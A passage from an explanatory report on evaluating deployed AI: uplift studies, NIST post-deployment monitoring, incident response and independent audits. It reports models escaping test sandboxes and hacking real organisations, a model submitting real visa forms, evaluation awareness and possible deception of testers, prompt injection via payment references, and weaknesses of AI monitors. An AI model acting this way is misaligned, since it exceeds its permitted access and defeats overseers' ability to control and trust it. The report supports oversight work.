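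The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. That is often too few. Imagine that the hospital splits 110 doctors into two groups of 55 and counts how many finish a correct note within five minutes. With the assistant, 33 succeed (60%), and without it 25 do (45%). The difference is 14.5 percentage points, with a standard error of:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 55 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 55) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 points

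The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 33 points, so the assistant might help a lot or hinder slightly. With four times as many doctors and the same success rates, the interval would be about 5 to 24 points. Paskov and colleagues leave statistical validity out of their analysis because the practitioners' concerns were mostly about other things, but readers of a small study that found "no uplift" should check how large an effect it could have missed.

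Of the nine challenges the practitioners described, Paskov and colleagues rated only one as native to language models, that the AI may change during the study. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer can update a model or its safety filters halfway through. If the hospital's vendor does this in week three, the doctors who took part in week one will have tested a different version from those who took part later, and the average result won't accurately describe either version.

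It is also difficult to keep the control group consistent. When AI tools are part of everyday work, it is hard to find people who don't use them, and members of the control group may use a chatbot on their phones, which would make the hospital's assistant look less useful than it is. Even if everyone follows the rules, what people can do without the newest model changes from year to year. Comparing a new model with an internet search measures something different from comparing it with last year's model, and a regulator may care about either.

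Users also differ in how well they work with AI, and they get better with practice. A study made up mostly of beginners may underestimate how much the model would help a skilled user, while one that trains all participants first may overestimate its effect on the public. In a study of misuse, the relevant user may be an attacker who has spent months learning to get the most out of the model, and researchers can't get a representative sample of such attackers through a recruitment agency.

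Participants' knowledge of the experiment can cause problems. People with the assistant may share its answers with colleagues in the control group. They may also try harder, or less hard, because of what they expect AI to do. Medical researchers deal with expectations by giving the control group a placebo, but a chatbot placebo is difficult to disguise.

Paskov and colleagues collected nine remedies. The table applies several of them to the hospital.

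| Threat | Proposed remedy | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the study | Versioned snapshots | Have the vendor keep one version running until the study ends |
| Nobody agrees on the right comparison | Shared conventions for baselines and controls | State exactly which tools the control group may use |
| Users differ in skill | Levelling AI literacy | Give every doctor the same training, and record their earlier experience |
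| The groups influence each other | Interference management | Assign whole clinics, so that colleagues are in the same group |
| Studies use different tasks | Standardised task libraries | Use the same mock consultations as other hospitals |

Several of these remedies create new problems. A frozen model makes the comparison clean, but the hospital may be using a newer one by the time the results come out. Equal training makes an effect easier to detect, but the hospital's other doctors may never get that training. Assigning whole clinics limits the sharing of answers, but doctors in one clinic tend to resemble each other, so the study needs more doctors for the same precision.

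Other remedies include extra analysis after the experiment, using AI to speed up the research, and security frameworks for handling sensitive findings. These frameworks matter because published studies often leave out key details of their methods for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a reassuring result is sound.

The interviews covered a small and fairly uniform group of experts. Most were men at US institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. AI companies run their own uplift studies, and their staff may face problems, or have found solutions, that the interviewed experts had not seen.

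One proposed remedy is a phased rollout, which turns an ordinary launch into an experiment. The hospital could introduce the assistant in five clinics in January and five more in April, choosing the order at random. Until April, the second group would serve as the control. The doctors would be treating real patients at their normal pace, which mock consultations can't fully imitate, but any serious error that earlier tests missed would now affect a real patient's record.

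## What should be checked after deployment?

Tests before release always miss some errors, so an organisation has to keep looking for them once people are using its system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST issued in March as AI 800-4, explains why early tests can't settle whether a system works and compiles the problems practitioners face in monitoring one.

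### What tests before release leave out

In most tests before release, evaluators decide what the model will see. Customers' input is less orderly, because they paste in half of a solicitor's letter, change language mid-sentence, or return to something they asked twenty minutes earlier.

An assistant can also give different answers to the same question, so one that correctly explained in testing how to unblock a card may still give a customer the wrong steps.

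People change how they use a system after its release. Customers who find the bank's assistant helpful with questions about fees may start asking it how to deal with their debts, which nobody tested. The facts can change too, as they did when the bank changed its overdraft fees.

A released system also has many parts besides the model. Rao and colleagues mention cloud servers, processors, tools, and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A fault in any of these can produce bad answers even if the model hasn't changed, and attackers can target all of them.

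Reported problems in released systems include invented facts, security exploits and sycophancy, where a model agrees with users instead of telling them the truth. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that systems can behave unexpectedly in use even after rigorous testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

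If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that a model might cooperate while it expects scrutiny and pursue other goals when it is unlikely to get caught. The warning does not include an estimate of how often this happens. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real.

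Monitoring can help show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose the bank's assistant declines 99% of requests for investment advice in tests but only 93% in real conversations. Customers may word their requests in ways the testers didn't anticipate. To check this, the bank can strip the personal details from the real requests and run them in the test environment. If the assistant still declines only 93%, the wording probably explains the gap. If it declines 99%, something about the test environment is changing its behaviour. The cause could be evaluation awareness or a more ordinary difference, such as a missing conversation history.

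### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Even when tests resemble real use closely, there are rarely enough of them to rule out uncommon failures. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and the model never fails. As with a red team's clean result, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. It is the rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

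With 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Few developers could run and grade 30 million tests, but users would produce that many conversations in three days. A developer that first releases the system to 1% of its users gets 100,000 real conversations on the first day, over thirty times as many as in the tests it ran before deployment. The limited release also reduces the damage if something is wrong.

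The bound holds only if the tests are like a random sample of real use. If one conversation in ten involves a situation the tests never included, the tests provide no evidence about a million uses a day.

Real use reveals rare failures only if someone notices them. Suppose 0.01% of conversations fail, which amounts to 1,000 a day. Staff who read 500 randomly chosen conversations a day will find a failure about once every 20 days. If 1% of affected users complain, the developer gets ten complaints a day, a much faster warning. But people complain only about failures they can see, and a customer who has just received the fraudsters' phone number from the bank's own app thinks the assistant has helped.

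### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. NIST defines each in general terms, so the measurements in this table are examples of what the bank might choose.

| Category | Question | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of answers about fees that match the current price list |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | The share of replies that arrive within five seconds |
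| Human factors | Do people understand the system, and are its outputs good? | The share of customers who mistake a mortgage estimate for a binding quote |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | The number of payment references containing instructions that the assistant followed |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and policies? | The share of conversations in which it gives investment advice, which the bank forbids |
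| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | The share of customers in financial difficulty who reach a debt adviser, before and after the launch |

The categories overlap. If the assistant leaks account details after an attack, that is a security failure and probably a compliance failure as well.

Software companies have long monitored their products, and Rao and colleagues trace the current approach to DevOps, a way of building checks into development that was spreading by 2008. Operational monitoring fits easily into those routines. Spring and Bawa, who want AI testing to be part of ordinary software testing, would presumably start there. But a standard monitoring tool that checks for slow replies and error messages wouldn't detect a reply that quoted last year's fees.

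Even a simple functionality measure needs a threshold at which someone has to act. Suppose the assistant normally answers 94% of questions correctly, and staff mark a random sample of 400 every week. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the bank might investigate when the weekly score falls below 91.6%, two standard errors under the normal level. If the assistant's true accuracy slips to 92%, the score will fall below that threshold in only about four weeks out of ten. The bank could mark more answers, or look at several weeks together, which would catch a slow decline sooner than treating each week separately.

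Human factors are harder to measure because they depend on what people think and do. One workshop participant told NIST that most people ignore pop-up surveys, except those who are unhappy. The bank would learn more by phoning 100 customers who had asked about repaying a mortgage early and asking them what they thought the answer meant.

### How NIST compiled AI 800-4

The centre, then called CAISI, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal employees and another for 26 outside experts. The third had 157 participants, who joined through the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that works with the agency. About 200 outside experts took part across the workshops, including model developers, companies that deploy AI, academics and third-party evaluators.

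The researchers also reviewed published papers, starting with 23 and ending with 87. They drafted the categories from both the first papers and suggestions generated with three language models, then revised them after the workshops. At the largest workshop, participants came up with their own categories before they saw NIST's, which reduced the risk that they would just agree with the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by topic.

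Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the excerpts from the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That is plausible, but the organisers invited the experts at the smaller workshops, and comment counts measure what participants discussed rather than how often monitoring fails. The literature review also ended in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the test incidents of 2026.

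### Why monitoring is difficult

Workshop participants often didn't know what to measure, which tools to trust or what to do when they found something odd. Methods that work for one system may not suit another. Real use also doesn't come with correct answers to check replies against, so when a customer asks an assistant why a payment has vanished, someone has to investigate before they can judge its reply.

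This is worse because the developer of a model usually can't see how the bank uses it unless the bank tells it, and the bank knows little about the model's training. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. A bank that rents a model usually lacks these samples too. It may also not know which AI systems its staff use, since some will use personal accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no central organisation able to monitor its use, and the developer can't take it back.

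Systems also change faster than people can check them. A supplier may add a feature before the bank using the system has worked out how to monitor it. Human reviewers can't keep up with millions of conversations, so organisations use other language models to assess many of them.

Many organisations have little reason to look hard for problems after deployment. A company that reports an incident may suffer for it, while competitors that don't report theirs avoid the harm. Workshop participants also complained of paperwork that can delay a field study for months. They mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to find. For example, the bank already counts complaints, so it may treat a fall in complaints as proof that the assistant is improving, even if customers have given up on it.

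Monitoring is also expensive, particularly when people have to review the results or an agent works on a task for hours. Some researchers expect developers to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model because its behaviour is easier to follow, a trade-off they call a "monitorability tax".

AI 800-4 describes these problems but has no procedure for solving them. NIST calls the collection of problems the report's main contribution. The questions it leaves open include who should do the monitoring, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit. If a vendor claims to monitor its product "in line with AI 800-4", a buyer still has to ask what the vendor measures, how often, and who acts on the results.

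### Monitoring and privacy

The most informative records are often also the most private. To find out how the penny payment tricked the assistant, the bank's staff have to read the payment reference and the conversation that followed. Those records may also show which customers are behind on the rent or paying for medical treatment.

Chan and colleagues, whose research Rao and colleagues cite, warn that the timestamps and details in an incident report could identify a user even when the record carries only an anonymous label. For example, a conversation about inheriting the only lighthouse in a small town identifies the customer.

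Developers can study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic's Clio tool looks for patterns in how people use the company's models, and Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, a summary might show that questions about debt doubled in March, but not why the assistant gave one customer dangerous advice. Clio also can't determine for certain what users intended.

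The bank could keep simple counts for every conversation, have authorised staff read a small random sample, and save the full text for longer only when a customer complains or an automatic check finds something suspicious. This would protect most customers' privacy, but failures that nobody flagged would be harder to investigate because the bank would already have deleted the text. A shorter storage period is more suitable for a service that gives out opening hours than for one that can move money.

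Privacy also limits what organisations can tell each other. The bank may need to send the developer an example of a failure, but the law may forbid sharing personal data without consent, and the developer may have promised its business customers confidentiality. An invented conversation that triggers the same fault can often replace the real one.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

Monitoring sometimes uncovers a failure that needs an immediate response. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on how organisations should handle such incidents, and it published the findings that autumn as IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. They discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

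Most organisations already have a plan for cyberattacks, often based on NIST's guide SP 800-61. Such a plan would cover the penny payment, because there is an attacker and the bank can block the account. It would not cover the out-of-date overdraft fees, because nobody attacked the assistant. The security team might never hear about that problem, even if it cost thousands of customers money.

NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned lines of work. One updates cybersecurity practices to deal with attacks on AI. The other covers misuse and malfunction, especially where they threaten national security or public safety. An ordinary malfunction, such as a billing error at a bank, seems unlikely to be a priority for either.

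The future work listed in IR 8621 includes revising SP 800-61, helping model developers prepare, improving how organisations collect evidence and share information, and clarifying who does what. When the assistant passes on a fraudulent phone number, the bank has the record of the conversation, the developer may be able to make the model more resistant, and the customer needs a warning. Unless they agree on responsibilities beforehand, each may wait for another to act. For now, IR 8621 records what participants thought and what NIST may do next, so an organisation can't use it as a response plan.

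### The test incidents of 2026

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts benchmarks, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory.

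An incident need not involve hacking. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

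Nobody knows how common these incidents are. According to Johnson, researchers at frontier companies thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer. They were speculating, but they couldn't rule it out, which suggests that companies were not monitoring their tests well enough to know.

The incidents also show that developers need to monitor models during training and testing, not only after release as is usual. A model that the public can't use yet may still be able to reach public websites.

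### Ten practices for training and testing

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), published ten voluntary practices for dealing with such incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

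The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set or undermine human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an agent may cause an incident even if nobody explicitly forbade what it did. Examples from NSA (2026) include bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data and exploiting security flaws to gain access.

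Under this definition, the penny payment would not cause a control incident. The agencies count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed actions, because an attacker gave the instruction. The payment would still cause a cybersecurity incident, so the bank needs a response plan that covers both kinds of incident.

The practices also cover near-misses, events that could easily have become control incidents but didn't. If an agent tries to reach an outside server and a firewall happens to block it, nobody is harmed, but the developer has learned that nothing else would have stopped the agent.

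| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring tools themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit the damage and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before the agent starts again |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

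The advice on preparation would have been relevant to several of the 2026 incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. Where possible, it should reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. Its instructions should make the limits of the task clear. But the agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently, so written instructions can't be the only protection.

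Organisations should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and should rehearse doing so. The agencies recommend agreeing in advance how to score an incident's severity, setting up a way for outsiders to report incidents, and working with independent auditors. Outsiders need a reporting channel because the victim may notice an incident first, and a company that finds an unfamiliar intruder on its server has no obvious way of knowing that it comes from another company's test.

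Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their agents, because testing produces so much data. Johnson reports that the new guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, but an AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors. A sensible compromise is to let software block forbidden connections and AI monitors sort the remaining activity. People would then review the serious cases and a random sample of those the monitors passed as harmless, because otherwise nobody would find out what the monitors miss.

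The guidance also calls for senior executives, once briefed by staff on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. An engineer facing a deadline is poorly placed to make that decision alone.

### Who has to hear about an incident

Companies have been slow to report some incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini break-ins, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

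Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such escapes. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set the usual deadline at 72 hours. But all three states define these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition. The EU has separate reporting duties under its AI Act.

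Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force went further in October, saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately and putting Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. The ten practices that appeared the next day are still voluntary.

Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants in NIST's monitoring workshops complained that incident monitoring depended heavily on news coverage. A database may therefore record an AI system that insults a celebrity but miss one that gives 5,000 pensioners slightly wrong tax advice. An increase in entries could reflect more failures, more users or more journalists covering AI.

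### Using the findings in the next round of tests

Rao and colleagues want organisations to use what they learn from monitoring to improve the system and design more realistic tests for the next release. A developer can start by comparing earlier test results with what happened in use.

Suppose 900 of the bank's 1,000 benchmark questions were about fees and transfers, and the assistant got 96% of them right. The other 100 were about cards, and it got 76% right:

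0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 76% = 94%

After the launch, monitoring shows that 40% of customers' questions are about cards. With the same accuracy on each topic, the overall result would be:

0.60 × 96% + 0.40 × 76% = 88%

If staff mark a large sample of real conversations and find that about 88% of answers are right, the different mix of questions is enough to explain the fall from 94%. The bank should put more card questions in its next benchmark and work on that topic first. If only 80% are right, something else is wrong too. Customers may be asking harder questions than the testers did, or the new version of the model may be worse.

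The bank can also turn individual failures into tests. After discovering that the assistant was quoting old overdraft fees, it could write 20 differently worded questions about them, remove anything that identifies a customer, and check that the faulty version of the assistant fails and the repaired one passes. It should also test for the underlying cause by changing an entry on a practice help page and measuring how long the assistant keeps quoting the old figure. Otherwise the same fault will return the next time the bank changes its transfer fee.

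Tests based on real conversations also probably look less artificial to the model, which may make evaluation awareness less of a problem. Giving the developer all of them would risk contamination, so the bank can share half of the new cases to help with repairs and keep the other half for the test before release.

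## What counts as an audit, and how independent must it be?

If only the bank monitors its assistant and turns each failure into a new test, customers and regulators have only the bank's word for the results. An audit gives them someone else's judgement. How far they can rely on it depends largely on what the auditor could see and who could change the report before publication.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as one kind of assessment, a broader term that also covers a single test or fact-check. By that definition, the bank's red-team exercise was an assessment. It would become part of an audit if someone compared the results with a stated requirement and checked what the bank had done in response.

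### Four things people call an audit

| Type | Criteria | Evidence | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review by staff who did not build the system | The organisation's own policies and risk limits | Test records, code, interviews with colleagues | Before release and at intervals afterwards |
| Technical audit of a model or application | Accuracy, security or fairness requirements for that system | The auditor's own tests, logs, sometimes the model's weights | Before release, and again after major changes |
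| Audit of an organisation's management system | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, records, interviews, samples of past work | At least once a year while a certificate lasts |
| Audit of a developer's safety commitments | The developer's own published safety policy | Internal risk reports, test results, records of decisions, interviews | Periodic, or after a major release or incident |

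An internal review costs little, and the reviewers can see almost everything. If the bank's fraud department passes the assistant, customers know that people with no stake in its design found no reason to stop the launch. But those people work for a company that wants to launch. Brundage and colleagues warn of groupthink, and of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a release early. Outsiders can learn more from an internal review if they are allowed to read it. For one of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR had access to a draft of the company's internal review, five passages that were not in the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

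A technical audit covers one version of one system. If an auditor tries many forms of the penny-payment attack and the assistant resists them all, the bank has good evidence that this version resists those attacks. The result is weak evidence about the model the developer supplies two weeks later.

An AI system can do poorly in a technical audit and still count as audited. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can truthfully call a tool "audited" after a poor result.

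A developer can break its own safety rule without putting anyone in danger, so auditors who check its commitments may reach different conclusions about compliance and risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer can also be dangerous while following a weak rule, so a pass in this kind of audit shows only that the company did what it promised.

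### What NIST asks for

One outcome in the AI Risk Management Framework lets organisations use in-house assessors. The same outcome calls for them to consult users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Elsewhere in the framework, NIST notes that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. It also recommends, as good practice, separating the people who build a model from those who verify and validate it.

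In AI 600-1, NIST suggests policies for internal and external evaluation of risky capabilities and safeguards. It also suggests contract clauses that let an organisation evaluate a supplier's processes and standards, which the bank could use to examine how its developer tests new versions. The document lists "auditing and assessment" among the governance tools that organisations can apply to generative AI, but gives no procedure for using them.

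AI 600-1 doesn't require an outside auditor either, so the bank could have its own compliance department review the assistant and then say it had assessed it "in line with the NIST framework."

NIST does not certify AI systems, so a vendor that advertises a "NIST-certified" model is wrong. NIST does validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, jointly with Canada's cyber security centre after accredited laboratories have tested them against a federal standard. Its closest equivalent for AI is the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which publishes scores but doesn't approve anything.

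### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, contains requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation defines which activities are covered, writes an AI policy, and assesses its systems' risks and their possible effects on people and society. It compares its controls with a list of 38 in an annex and has to justify leaving any out. It then carries out internal audits, has senior managers review the results, and corrects any problems it finds.

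ISO and IEC write the standard but don't issue certificates. A company that wants one pays a certification body. The body's auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then check whether staff follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements for AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology. Under the general standard, a certifier may not consult on a management system it certifies. Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers comply.

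None of these auditors has to find that a model is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list attacks that a system must resist. Suppose the bank's procedures call for a risk assessment before every release and a monthly review of complaints. The auditor samples ten releases, finds a risk assessment for each, and confirms in interviews that staff know what to do with a complaint. The bank passes, even if the assistant would still read out a fraudster's phone number. The auditor would object if staff had known about that weakness and ignored their own procedure for fixing it.

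A buyer also has to check the certificate's scope, which may be limited to one product or one part of the company. Certified companies are not allowed to use the certifier's mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and in 2026 its models broke into outside systems during tests. The certificate did not cover whether a particular model would stay inside its test environment, so the break-ins don't show that the certifier made a mistake.

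The certificate is still useful to later technical auditors, who need to know who is responsible for each system and to see the records of its testing. A certified company should be able to provide both.

### What an auditor can learn from queries, internals and staff

An auditor with an ordinary account can send a model prompts and read the answers. With that access, the auditor can prove that a fault exists and estimate how often those prompts trigger it, but can rarely rule a fault out. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave only when it reads a secret sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, such sequences. An auditor who tries a million of them at random has a one in ten billion chance of finding the secret one.

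An auditor who queries only the model could also misjudge the product built on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said a weaker model could outperform a stronger one if it had a better harness, the software around an agent. She also said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

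An auditor with access to a model's weights can train away its refusals and measure what it could do without them. Saved versions from different stages of training show when a behaviour appeared. Developers may also share the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which they often summarise or hide from customers. Training data helps too, and in the hidden-objective experiment that Rao and colleagues cite, the team without it failed. Even with this access, researchers can't reliably determine a model's aims from its weights, and its chain of thought may not include all the reasoning behind its actions.

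Auditors can learn from documents and staff what happened inside a company, including who ignored a warning, and how confident the company is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. An auditor could not have learned these details by querying the model.

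Company documents need checking too. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how its models were being used. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

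Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important. Developers may use their most dangerous models only internally, where customers can't test them, and may publish less about safeguards to avoid helping attackers. More capable models may also be better at deceiving testers or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### AVERI's assurance levels

A January 2026 paper by Brundage and co-authors proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and several of his co-authors work at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of frontier developers.

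At AAL-1, which the paper equates with best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither of these two levels is feasible yet.

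The levels measure how sure the auditor can be, and a high level doesn't mean the company is safe. A developer could do badly in a thorough AAL-2 audit while a competitor does well in a shallower one.

The audits would cover four groups of risks: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at computing hardware and decision-making as well as models, because a model can do harm before its public release. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. Under this rule, the bank's 94% benchmark result would have expired when the developer replaced the model.

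To protect independence, the paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. A new non-profit would oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies.

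The proposal covers companies that develop frontier models and keep the weights private, so it would apply to the bank's supplier but not to the bank. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if demand for audits grew, although the paper states that contributors don't speak for their employers. The proposal does not settle what auditors should check companies against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing can't work without meaningful safety standards and strong reasons for companies to follow them.

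### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. For that review, it read the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

At about the same time, METR tested a different format with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR assessed the companies during a fixed month and intends such assessments to be periodic, so their timing doesn't depend on product launches.

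Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under the older terms, Anthropic could block publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so the company had chosen all the evidence they saw.

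The new arrangement began in October with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

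In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only information in predefined categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

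Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how one company doubled the speed of its research might help others do the same. But METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether they would have read it differently.

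### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. In November 2026, it went further and announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine different parts of its safety work (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
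| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well) | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |

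OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that OpenAI may ask it to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo Research also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

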